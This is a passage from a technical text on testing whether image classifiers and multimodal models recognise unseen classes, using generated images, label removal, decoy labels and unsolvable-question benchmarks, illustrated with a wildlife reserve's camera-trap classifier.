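The formula assumes that every wrong picture shows a known class, but some may show a different unseen class. Suppose 20% of the reserve's "bushpigs" are warthogs and another 30% are wild boar, which are also missing from the classifier's list of classes. If 90% of the warthogs and 10% of the wild boar get high confidence, the high-confidence rate for real bushpigs is (0.40 − 0.18 − 0.03)/0.50, or 38%. Correcting only for the warthogs would give 27.5%, which is an average over bushpigs and wild boar.

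## Separating the effect of a new class from the effect of a generated image

Suppose the reserve adds pangolins to its list of unseen classes. Rangers rarely photograph them, so the team generates 100 pictures, confirms that they show pangolins, and finds that its system rejects 70 of them. The classifier may have had low confidence because it was never trained on pangolins or because the pictures were generated. In the second case, the system might reject many generated zebras too. The 70% rejection rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first is a reason to expect the system to reject real pangolins.

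### What sets generated images apart

A trained network can easily find generator traces that people struggle to see. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* trained a ResNet-50 to tell four generators apart, and the network was almost never wrong, even though all four generators had received the same prompts. People who studied nine images from each of two generators correctly identified which of the two had made a new image only 63% of the time.

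The traces are present in many aspects of an image. A small network identified the generator correctly 99.8% of the time from only 38 measurements of texture. A ResNet-50 was right 60% of the time from the silhouette of the main object alone, compared with 25% for guessing. A written description of the background was enough for about 71% accuracy. For example, FLUX.2 tended to produce warm backgrounds, and Qwen-Image tended to produce dark and green ones.

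Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, used three of the same generators to make 60,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and trained 17 networks to tell them from the real photographs. The networks were right on 97% to 99.9% of new images. When the generated images came from a fourth generator not used in training, accuracy fell to between 79% and 96%. The networks still scored these images as more likely to be generated than real photographs (AUROC was above 98%), but many of the scores fell below the threshold for labeling an image as generated.

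Images from recent generators are also harder for general-purpose detectors to identify. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports an average AUROC above 99% for three detectors on generators released in 2022 or earlier, and between 79% and 95% on five generators from 2026. So traces are becoming harder to recognise for a detector that has to handle many generators, but a network trained on a particular generator can still find them.

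### How classifiers respond to generated known classes

A trace that a specialised detector can find won't necessarily affect a classifier of animals. Khan and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs on the generated versions of the same classes. These are four of the 17:

| Classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% |
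| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| MNASNet-1.0 | 81.7% | 74.3% |

The best classifier lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy, so the images had largely kept their content despite obvious traces of generation. ResNet-50 lost 9 points on the same images, so a tester can't measure the effect of generation on one classifier and assume it is the same for another. A few of the errors may be due to wrong content (one generator had drawn bulls instead of bullfrogs, though Khan and colleagues replaced the wrong images they found). Accuracy also doesn't show whether confidence has dropped. A classifier could label every generated zebra correctly and still be unsure enough for the system to reject many of them.

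Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, did measure unfamiliarity. Their benchmark, BROAD, treats generated images as a type of shift in their own right, alongside new classes, adversarial attacks, corruptions such as blur, and pictures that contain several known classes. (*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts them as an appearance shift.) For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they made 25 pictures with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and 25 with Stable Diffusion 2. AUROC in this table is the chance that a generated image of a known class looks less familiar than a real one, using confidence as the score:

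| Images | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, vision transformer | AUROC, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 74% | – | 85% | – |
| BigGAN | 89% | 41% | 86% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47% | 70% | 56% | 75% |

The ResNet-50 was less confident on images from Stable Diffusion 2 than on real photographs, but more confident on images from BigGAN. The effect also depends on the score. With GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, the ResNet-50's AUROC was 76% on BigGAN and 55% on Stable Diffusion 2, whereas with confidence it was higher on Stable Diffusion 2. A tester therefore can't assume that generated images will always score as less familiar than real ones.

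In theory, a classifier that can recognise generated images could label all of them correctly and still be wrong about every real one. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) examines this possibility with recreated versions of ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A classifier was able to tell the real images from the recreated ones with high but not perfect accuracy. The paper nevertheless concludes that, with modern generators, the error on generated images gives at least a rough indication of the error on real ones.

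### Syn-IS: generated images of unseen classes

Long and colleagues built Syn-IS, a generated counterpart to their benchmark of real images graded by distance from the known classes. They wrote prompts by combining class names from ImageNet-21k with 51 styles, such as "watercolor", "film noir" and "papercut collage", and used CLIP to sort the prompts into eight levels of distance in class and eight in appearance. They then used SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, to make 5,000 images for each of the 64 combinations. They tested eight unfamiliarity scores, all on a single ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet photographs.

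They summarised each score by its sensitivity, the slope of a straight line fitted to its results across the levels. If $x_i$ is the average AUROC at level $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all eight levels,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(x_i-\bar{x})(i-4.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(i-4.5)^2}\right|$$

For confidence, sensitivity to distance in class was 5.59 on real images. AUROC therefore rose by about 5.6 points per level, or 39 points from the first level to the last. On generated images the sensitivity was 2.33, a rise of only about 16 points. Here are five of the eight scores, with the same measure for FPR95:

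| Score | AUROC, real | AUROC, generated | FPR95, real | FPR95, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.59 | 2.33 | 6.01 | 4.36 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 2.71 | 6.79 | 7.96 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 5.32 |
| k-NN | 6.64 | 3.30 | 6.68 | 6.79 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.24 |

The AUROC slopes became flatter for most scores because detection was better at the lowest levels. Generated images looked somewhat unfamiliar to the classifier even when their class was very close to a known one, which left less room for improvement at higher levels. Long and colleagues suggest that the classifier was partly responding to patterns specific to generated images.

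This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. With FPR95, sensitivity fell for only one of the eight scores, confidence. The levels are also not quite comparable, because Long and colleagues graded real images by image features but generated images by the text of their prompts. A papercut of an animal may also look unfamiliar whether a person or a generator made it.

The styles also had their own effect on detection. On real images, greater distance in appearance worsened detection for seven of the eight scores. On Syn-IS, it improved detection for five, probably because the most extreme styles looked unfamiliar regardless of class. The Mahalanobis score was slightly more sensitive to appearance (2.91) than to class (2.71).

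GradNorm became much worse at detecting unseen classes on Syn-IS, which Long and colleagues attribute to how many objects the images contain. GradNorm tends to treat an image as unfamiliar when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over many classes. Photographs in ImageNet-21k often contain several objects, which makes an even spread more likely. Each Syn-IS prompt names one object, so the image usually contains only that object and the probabilities are more concentrated.

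No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with newer generators. Its figures describe one generator from several years ago and one ResNet-50, so they are no basis for correcting a test today. The design also had an avoidable flaw, since every comparison used real images for the known classes and generated images for the unseen ones. Any response to an image being generated therefore counted as successful detection of a new class.

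### Comparing four groups of images

The remedy is to generate known classes as well, in the same way as the unseen ones. This gives four groups:

| | Known class | Unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Photographs of zebras | Photographs of pangolins |
| Generated | Generated zebras | Generated pangolins |

Comparing real zebras with generated zebras shows the effect of generation when the class is familiar. Comparing generated zebras with generated pangolins shows the effect of the class. The team wants to know how the classifier responds to the fourth group, real pangolins, but usually has few or no images of them.

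Two earlier papers use parts of this design. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-FS-X, which adds known classes with a changed appearance so that testers can assess changes in class and appearance separately. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) compares classifiers' confidence on real and generated cats and dogs, which corresponds to the first column of the table. The comparison includes only images that the classifiers recognised correctly, so it leaves out those that generation may have affected most.

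For a fair comparison, the reserve should use the same generator, settings, prompt template and image processing for zebras and pangolins, and change only the name and description of the animal. It should also check the content of both groups of images by the same standard. Several known classes are better than one, since generation may affect images of zebras and warthogs differently.

Generated images of known classes also serve as a control for the labels the classifier assigns. Suppose the classifier labels most of the generated pangolins it accepts as spotted hyenas. If it also labels many generated impalas and warthogs as hyenas, the cause may be something about the generated images rather than a resemblance between pangolins and hyenas.

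### Predicting the missing group

Suppose the system rejects 5% of real known animals, 20% of generated known animals and 70% of generated pangolins. Using generated images raises the rejection rate for known animals by 15 percentage points. The simplest correction is to subtract those 15 points from 70%, which gives a predicted rejection rate of 55% for real pangolins.

Another option is to work with odds, the number of rejected images divided by the number accepted. For known animals, generation raises the odds from 5/95 (0.053) to 20/80 (0.25), a factor of 4.75. The odds for generated pangolins are 70/30, or 2.33. Dividing by 4.75 gives 0.49, which corresponds to a rejection rate of 33%. The same calculation with logarithms is a subtraction of log-odds:

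$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \left(\log\frac{0.20}{0.80} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right) \approx -0.71, \qquad p \approx 0.33$$

Log-odds are a natural choice when a system applies a threshold to a score. If generation raises every image's unfamiliarity score by the same amount, few images of known animals cross the threshold, because almost all of them start far below it. Many more images cross when a large share start close to it. The exact figure depends on how the scores are distributed. The log-odds formula assumes a logistic distribution, while a normal distribution would give 39%.

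A third possibility is that generation causes rejections independently of the class. In that case, since 95% of real images of known animals pass but only 80% of generated ones do, generation alone must reject about 16% of the images that would otherwise pass (1 − 0.80/0.95). Only 30% of generated pangolins pass, so about 36% of real ones would pass (0.30/0.84) and the system would reject 64%.

| Assumed effect of generation | Predicted rejection rate for real pangolins |
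|---|---|
| Adds the same number of percentage points for every class | 55% |
| Multiplies the odds of rejection by the same factor | 33% |
| Causes separate rejections, independent of class | 64% |

All three assumptions fit the measured rates equally well. They also all depend on generation affecting pangolins in much the same way as it affects known animals, which may be false. A generator that draws fine texture badly could change a pangolin's scales much more than a giraffe's patches.

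Only real photographs of pangolins can settle which prediction is right. With 20 photographs, the margin of error can be about 22 points either way, so an observed rate of 55% would still be compatible with 33%. With 80, it is about 11 points, which is enough to tell the two predictions apart. The photographs should come from the reserve's own cameras or very similar ones. Otherwise, differences between cameras will confound the result, just as differences between real and generated images do now.

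If there are no such photographs, the team can fill all four groups with images of another unseen class that rangers see often, such as ostriches. If the odds correction gives the best prediction for real ostriches, and then for cattle and donkeys, it is reasonable to guess that it will also do so for pangolins.

### Matching the image processing

Real and generated images can differ for reasons unrelated to the generator. For example, the reserve's cameras might save compressed files at a fixed size, with a grey tint at night and a strip showing the date. The team should give the generated images these features too. Khan and colleagues say the method they used to shrink their generated images is one likely reason those images differed from real CIFAR-10 photographs, so their detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of shrinking as well as those of generation.

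Matched processing won't remove every trace of the generator. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, the network that identified the generator was still right 99% of the time when the images had only 8 × 8 pixels, and 85% of the time at 2 × 2. Heavy blurring didn't lower its accuracy. Degrading the reserve's images would therefore make the animals unrecognizable before it made the traces undetectable. Matching should aim to remove avoidable differences, and the known-class control can measure the effect of the rest.

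Many generators work on a compressed version of the image and produce the final pixels with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The traces left by the autoencoder can be tested separately. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real ImageNet photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, without generating anything new, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73% to about 70%. For classifiers that used only fine detail, it fell from 52% to about 37%, so the autoencoder alone does considerable damage to fine detail.

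The reserve could pass its real zebra photographs through the generator's autoencoder and then give the results to the classifier. If this raised the rejection rate from 5% to 12%, the autoencoder would account for roughly half of the increase to 20% seen with generated zebras. But re-encoding real photographs doesn't make them equivalent to generated ones. When *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* applied the same autoencoder to images from all four generators, the network still identified the source generator more than 99% of the time.

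Training a classifier on some generated images to get it used to them would produce a different classifier. After Khan and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on generated images, its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 94% to 52%. Training only on generated images can also make a classifier worse at detecting new classes. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 70% on real unseen classes for a ResNet-50 trained this way, compared with 86% for one trained on real photographs.

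### Using several generators

Generators differ so much that a control made with one is no use for testing with images from another. *Data Safety* (2026) compares two generated datasets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Classifiers did about as well on one as on real images but clearly worse on the other, where all of them tended to mistake frogs for birds and cats. A tester with only the second dataset might have attributed these errors to the classifiers rather than to the generated images.

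The reserve should therefore generate known animals with every generator it uses and correct each result separately. Here is an invented example, with a rejection rate of 5% for real known animals:

| Generator | Generated known animals rejected | Generated pangolins rejected | Prediction from percentage points | Prediction from odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 55% | 33% |
| B | 6% | 60% | 59% | 55% |

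Generator B is more useful because the classifier responds to its images of known animals almost as it does to real images. The correction is therefore small, and the choice of formula hardly matters. The team can select such a generator using known classes alone, before looking at any results for pangolins.

A small gap for zebras doesn't guarantee a small effect for pangolins. Traces might make some images look stranger while a clean composition makes others look more familiar, and these effects could cancel out for zebras but not for pangolins. The team can look for this by comparing the full range of confidence on real and generated zebras, not only the rejection rates. If two generators with small gaps still give very different results for pangolins, the team should report the range of results.

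### When generated images are too clean

Generated images are often tidier than real ones. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) had a language model describe real photographs, then gave the descriptions to four image generators to produce images with similar content. They trained detectors on CLIP's features to tell the generated images from the photographs. The images that the detectors scored as more likely to be generated tended to look cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished, while messier conditions were associated with scores typical of real photographs.

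Such images may be easier to classify than real ones, as BigGAN's were for the ResNet-50. Generated zebras would then be a poor imitation of the reserve's photographs, in which animals are often blurred, far away or half out of the frame. For pangolins, the bias could be in either direction, because a clear view might emphasise their differences from known animals or the features they share with one.

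The team could also base prompts on captions of its own zebra photographs, including the bad ones, replacing "zebra" with "pangolin" wherever the scene still makes sense. It could ask for flaws too. A fifth of the prompts in *GenSyn10* specify difficult conditions, such as an animal cropped at the edge of the frame, partly hidden or slightly blurred by motion.

The same corrections apply when generation makes images look more familiar, but they can become very unstable. Suppose the system rejects 5% of real known animals, 1% of generated known animals and 40% of generated pangolins. Adding the 4-point difference back predicts that the system will reject 44% of real pangolins, while the odds correction predicts 78%. If the 1% came from one rejection in 100 images, one more rejection would lower the odds prediction to 63%. The team would need many hundreds of generated known animals to estimate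 such a low rate well enough for the odds correction to be useful.

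## Testing models that take their labels as text

Some models take their labels from the user as text, so changing the labels requires no retraining. If the reserve switched to one of these models, its rangers could add "pangolin" to the list of labels in a few seconds. But the list would still be finite, and a model that has to choose from it would give any unlisted animal one of the listed names.

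An unlisted class is one that is missing from the user's list of labels, whether or not the model saw it in pretraining. Large models learn from web images of almost everything, so a model may have seen pangolins even if "pangolin" is not on the list.

### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector $v$, and the other turns a text such as "a photo of a zebra" into a vector $t_i$ of the same length. The score for each label is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

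$$s_i = \frac{v \cdot t_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t_i \rVert}$$

CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies softmax. Here are two invented photographs, with the other labels scoring too low to matter:

| Photograph | Highest similarities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | zebra 0.30, giraffe 0.24, impala 0.22 | 99.7% |
| Pangolin | spotted hyena 0.22, warthog 0.18, lion 0.17 | 97.6% |

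The pangolin matches every label poorly, but softmax uses only the differences, as it does in an ordinary classifier.

Adding the label "none of these" would help only if photographs of unlisted animals happened to be more similar to that phrase than to the listed names. CLIP computes the similarity between an image and the phrase from those two alone. Deleting "zebra" from the list doesn't change it, so the phrase can't function as "none of the other labels".

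### Removing an image's own label

Text labels make testing very easy, because deleting a class's name is enough to make that class unlisted. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, ran six CLIP-style models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each model classified every photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run was therefore wrong, and a good system would have rejected it.

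Both runs use the same photographs, so differences in camera or framing can't make detection look better than it is. Most of the resulting cases are also hard because similar labels remain. For example, ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so removing "beagle" still leaves several similar hounds.

The models' accuracy with the full list was 62% to 79%. Confidence separated correct answers from the forced errors with an AUROC of 79% to 84%. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct. For CLIP, the figure was 46%, compared with 38% if it had accepted every answer.

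More than half of the answers in this test came from images whose label was not listed, so the acceptance rate is more useful here. At that threshold, the six models still accepted between 53% and 69% of these images, as calculated from the published counts.

In the experiment, a threshold on raw similarity worked less well than one on confidence, even though the pangolin's similarities were low. CLIP's AUROC was 72% with raw similarity and 80% with confidence.

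The reserve could run the same test on its own photographs by deleting "leopard" from the list and then "impala". It would need accurately labelled photographs and would have to check the list for labels that overlap. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so after one is deleted, the other may still be correct.

### Decoy labels and longer lists

Miller and colleagues also added decoys, which are extra entries that count as a rejection if the model chooses them. Some were random strings such as "braxl", and others were random vectors that bypassed the text encoder. These are the results for four of the models with 2,500 random strings:

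| Model | Unlisted images still given a listed name | Accuracy without decoys | Accuracy with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| SigLIP | 52% | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| ImageBind | 46% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| LanguageBind | 42% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

Without decoys, the first column would be 100% for every model. The decoys therefore prevented between 30% and 58% of the errors, but they also made the models misclassify some images of listed classes that they would otherwise have got right. The trade-off could be far worse when the decoys were random vectors. With these, SigLIP gave a listed name to fewer than 5% of unlisted images, but its accuracy fell to 21%. Random vectors had almost no effect on another model, CoCa.

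In some models, the decoys mostly caught low-confidence errors that a confidence threshold would also have caught. A few strings, such as "awy" with ImageBind, worked much better than the rest, and nobody knows why. Choosing the best strings by their results on generated pangolins would carry the same risk as fitting a score to those examples.

Models that locate objects in a picture often have a built-in entry for "background", but the seven that Miller and colleagues tested still produced an average of 20 to 300 wrong detections per image when their labels did not include the objects shown. Many of these detections had low confidence, but at a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 22% of the remaining detections were correct.

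Listing every noun in the dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. When the team added names related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely, both accuracy and detection of unlisted classes declined. For the reserve, adding the dozen animals rangers expect to see is sensible, but adding every mammal could do more harm than good.

### Questions with the right answer missing

Multimodal language models answer in sentences, so they can at least say that no option fits. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether they do. The team took multiple-choice questions about images and made three kinds of unsolvable question:

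- **Missing answer:** the right option is gone, but the others are still plausible (820 questions).
- **Irrelevant options:** the options come from a different question (919).
- **Wrong image:** the question has nothing to do with the image (356).

First, they removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. They also checked the results by hand, because a deleted answer can leave a near-synonym behind. For example, if the deleted answer was "friends", "colleagues" might still be acceptable.

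Their main measure is dual accuracy. To pass, a model must answer the original question correctly and decline the unsolvable version, and it must do both in every rotated order of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare. Both versions are needed because a model that always answers "none of the above" would get every unsolvable question right. If a model answers 90% of the originals correctly and declines 60% of the unsolvable versions, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on how the errors overlap.

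The table shows dual accuracy for missing answers with three prompts. The first gave no hint, the second added "None of the above" as an option, and the third told the model to give that answer if every option was wrong.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 46% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 32% | 49% | 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86% | 5% | 29% | 26% |
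| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84% | 51% | 30% | 55% |
| CogVLM-17B | 72% | 1% | 39% | 4% |

Both hints usually helped, but the extra option made LLaVA-NeXT-34B worse, perhaps because "none of the above" was never the right answer in its training data. The instruction led CogVLM-17B to answer "none of the above" to most ordinary questions too. Results with one prompt may not carry over to another, so a tester should use the prompt that the deployed system uses.

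Training helped more than prompting. In an earlier version of the study, the team trained LLaVA-NeXT-13B on 10,000 questions, two fifths of them unsolvable. Its dual accuracy on missing answers rose from 18% to 48%.

A newer test uses videos. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right option from questions about video clips, and counted how often models noticed. These are four of the ten models they tested on EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos:

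| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Chose "None of the above" | Replied "none" when told it could | Noticed without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75% | 21% | 23% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75% | 11% | 6% | 0.0% |

The last three columns are not dual accuracies, so a model loses nothing in them by saying "none" too often. Even so, most of the figures are low, and without a hint almost every model picked a wrong option almost every time. InternVL3.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary questions but far worse at detecting a missing answer. Newer models may do better.

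Wang and colleagues also found that the models remained nearly as confident after the right option was removed. Showing more frames of the video improved ordinary accuracy but made the models less likely to detect that the right option was missing. For one model, repeating the last frame had little effect on detection, but adding new frames made it worse, so the cause was probably the extra content and not the longer input.

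Asking the models to check each option against the video helped considerably. On another video set, this raised the share of questions where Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" from 17% to 48%. But its ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, and its average answer grew from about 8 tokens (pieces of words) to more than 1,000.

### Plausible and implausible options

The choice of wrong options matters as much here as the choice of unseen classes does for an ordinary classifier. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about sound recordings. Most models struggled when the right answer was missing from a list of plausible options, but did much better when all the options were irrelevant. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, reached 84% on animal sounds with irrelevant options. An option like "happy" is easy to rule out when the question is which animal is making a sound.

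*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports the same pattern. It withheld the true class in 30% of its multiple-choice questions. Every model answered "None of the above" more often when that was correct than when it wasn't, so the models could detect a missing answer to some extent. But when the listed classes were plausible, most models guessed a wrong one. Tests with implausible options overstated this ability.

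A question about a generated bushpig should therefore list "warthog" as an option, not just "giraffe" and "lion". The tester should also ask the same question with "bushpig" on the list. If the model still can't pick the bushpig, it may have failed to answer "none" because it has trouble recognising the animal.

### Objects that do not exist

The training data of web-trained models probably includes most things that have a name, so some researchers invent objects instead. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built the Novel Visual References Dataset from 90 concepts. Thirty are familiar, such as a chair, thirty are hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty resemble nothing real. The prompts for the last group combined a shape, materials, structure, surface and colours.

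Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the 90 originals. The team then altered each one in 11 ways, including adding noise, changing the texture, deforming the shape and removing parts. Each alteration had up to 20 levels of strength, for a total of 19,176 images. Every object got an invented name, even familiar ones such as the chair, which became a "blomwich".

In one experiment, the model saw an original with its new name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 pairs of the same kind, with three ratings per pair. The experiment measures how far a new label extends, and the human ratings serve as the standard because an invented category such as "blomwich" has no biological definition.

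Largely the same changes affected human and model ratings. Removing parts or deforming the shape lowered ratings much more than changing the colour did. But the five models gave higher ratings than people did. By the tenth level of part removal or deformation, the average human rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models gave between 4 and 6. By the last level, people also rated wholly new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings for the two hardly differed.

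These high ratings may partly reflect a general tendency to agree. The team gave one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs showing completely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but it rated 30% of the pairs 6 ("agree"). A tester should include such pairs, since a model that accepts them isn't judging similarity very well.

The models were most likely to use a new name for a wholly new object and least likely to use one for a familiar object. They have no existing word for the new object, so they have fewer alternatives to the invented name. Renaming a familiar object therefore isn't a good substitute for testing with a new one.

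### Quality control for invented objects

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether each edit in the dataset made a clear change of the requested kind and no other changes. If an edit failed, the model rewrote the instruction for another attempt, up to ten times. It then reviewed the whole sequence for levels that moved back towards the original. Finally, it scored how intact the object was at each level so that the team could remove near-duplicates.

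The researchers also examined 100 pairs of neighbouring levels by hand and judged 18 to be noisy or undesirable. Some lacked the requested change, and in others the generator had removed one part but added another. Given the sample size, the true share of such pairs could plausibly be from 12% to 27%.

That figure applies to the more elaborate edits, not to the 90 originals. It understates the problem in long sequences, because many edits start from the previous edited image. If 18% of steps were bad and the errors were independent, only about 37% of five-step sequences would contain no bad edits ($0.82^5 \approx 0.37$). People and models rated the same images, so bad edits alone don't explain why the models gave higher ratings, but they do make it harder to tell which change caused a drop in ratings.

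Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models under test. It checked the edits, not the names, so the filtering is less circular than using a classifier to remove its own mistakes. Still, the filter may have favoured changes that this model detects easily.

### Questions about impossible things

In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 questions about 300 images. The images show surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, or existing fictional and mythological figures. AI tools made the first two kinds, and the third came from the web. A typical question is what a robotic horse consumes to keep its machinery running. A second person checked whether each question had a reasonable answer.

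The models could answer "5" to abstain. In one version they also saw four wrong options. The table shows how often they abstained on questions about the fused animals:

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 70% |
| LLaVA-7B | 3% | 97% |

Listing options made every model more likely to answer. But the prompt without options still asked for an option number, and the only number it mentioned was 5. That probably raised the abstention rates in the second column.

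As with "None of the above", a high abstention rate means little without a comparison on answerable questions. When Saadat and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers, it abstained on 97% of those too. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 15%.

Abstaining may also not always be right, since someone could sensibly treat the question as fiction and reply that a robotic horse runs on electricity. These questions test how a model handles a doubtful premise more than whether it can label an unfamiliar object. A more informative test for a classifier would be to show it the horse, list several animals and machines, and ask what the object is.

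### When confidence seemed to rise with novelty

A test can also fail because the model never learned the supposedly known classes. *RSAJEV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small multimodal model that takes an aerial photograph and a lettered list of land types, and answers with a letter. The study used real photographs of 21 types, 14 listed and seven unlisted.

The first version of the model had learned its letters from another dataset with 30 different labels. Its confidence had an AUROC of 39%, so it tended to be more confident about the unlisted types than the listed ones. When the team retrained the model on only the 14 listed types, the AUROC rose to 76%, and they concluded that the mismatched training had caused the reversal. The paper's abstract reports the reversal but not that retraining removed it.

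Before retraining, the model got only 27% of the listed types right, so its confidence was a poor guide for either group. This is the opposite of the fault in Balachandran's document test, where the supposedly unseen memos had been in the training data. Both faults produced an AUROC below 50%, and a tester who sees this should check the training data before concluding that the model is more confident on new classes because they are new.

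On a second set of aerial photographs, confidence did better from the start. Its AUROC was 73% with mismatched training and 96% after retraining. A score based on distance to example images had an AUROC above 90% in all four cases, so the model's internal features separated the groups much better than its letters did. To use that score, the reserve would need some real photographs of each listed animal, which it already has.

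### Requests outside a list of intents

Chatbots for banks and shops often sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "freeze my card" or "check my balance". Requests that fit none of them are out of scope. The best-known test is CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues published in 2019. It covers 150 intents from ten domains and includes 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Classifiers that handled the 150 intents well still struggled to identify out-of-scope requests.

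Later work separates unsupported requests by how close they are to the known intents. In *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found that unsupported requests from the same domain as the known intents were especially hard to reject. A banking chatbot may reject a question about the weather but treat "can my daughter use my card?" as a request to order a new card.

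If a language model receives the intents as a list in its prompt, the bank can delete one intent and rerun the real requests that belong to it, much as Miller and colleagues did with image labels. This takes little effort and requires no generated text. It also shows which intent the model chooses instead. If the model labels most requests to freeze a card as "report fraud", a person can decide whether that is a harmful mistake or a reasonable way to route the customer.

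The bank has to generate requests for needs that no customer has expressed yet, and novelty prompting can suggest topics. Someone should then remove any request that fits a listed intent. For example, "the machine swallowed my card" may fit "lost card". Requests that combine a listed need with an unlisted one, such as checking a balance and closing a deceased parent's account, need a separate group because neither a listed intent nor a plain rejection covers the whole request.

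## How far results on generated classes hold for real ones

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the strongest claim for generated tests. They argue that a team can use a classifier's training images to estimate how well it will detect unseen classes, without collecting real examples of those classes. If they are right, the reserve could choose between two classifiers before it has any photographs of pangolins.

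### A generator that aims for disagreement

Their method trains a GAN on the known classes and adds two terms to the quantity the generator minimises:

$$\text{GAN loss} + \lambda_p\, D(x, G(z)) - \lambda_s\, M(G(z))$$

$D$ is the visual distance between the generated image $G(z)$ and a training image $x$, computed from the features of a pretrained network. Minimising it keeps the generated images looking like the training images. $M$ measures how much an ensemble of separately trained classifiers disagrees about the image. It has a minus sign, so the generator is trained to produce images that the classifiers disagree about. The constants $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ weight the two terms.

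If classifier $t$ of $T$ gives the probabilities $p_t$, the disagreement is

$$M = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Here is the calculation for two classifiers:

| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
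| 100% snail | 100% copepod | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% snail, 50% copepod | 50% snail, 50% copepod | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% snail | 100% snail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$M$ is high only when the classifiers are fairly sure of different answers. Mukhoti and colleagues then filtered the images by $M$. For ImageNet, they kept those with $M$ between 0.4 and 0.8, because images below that range were too much like the known classes and images above it were too strange.

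The method leaves out errors that many classifiers share, as the last row of the table shows, and this is a problem for studying absorption. If every classifier in the ensemble confidently calls a bivalve a snail, $M$ is 0, so nothing steers the generator toward such an image and the filter would discard it. The filter would probably also discard the viceroy butterflies that all 525 classifiers in Galil's study tended to label as monarchs.

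### Does the order of models carry over?

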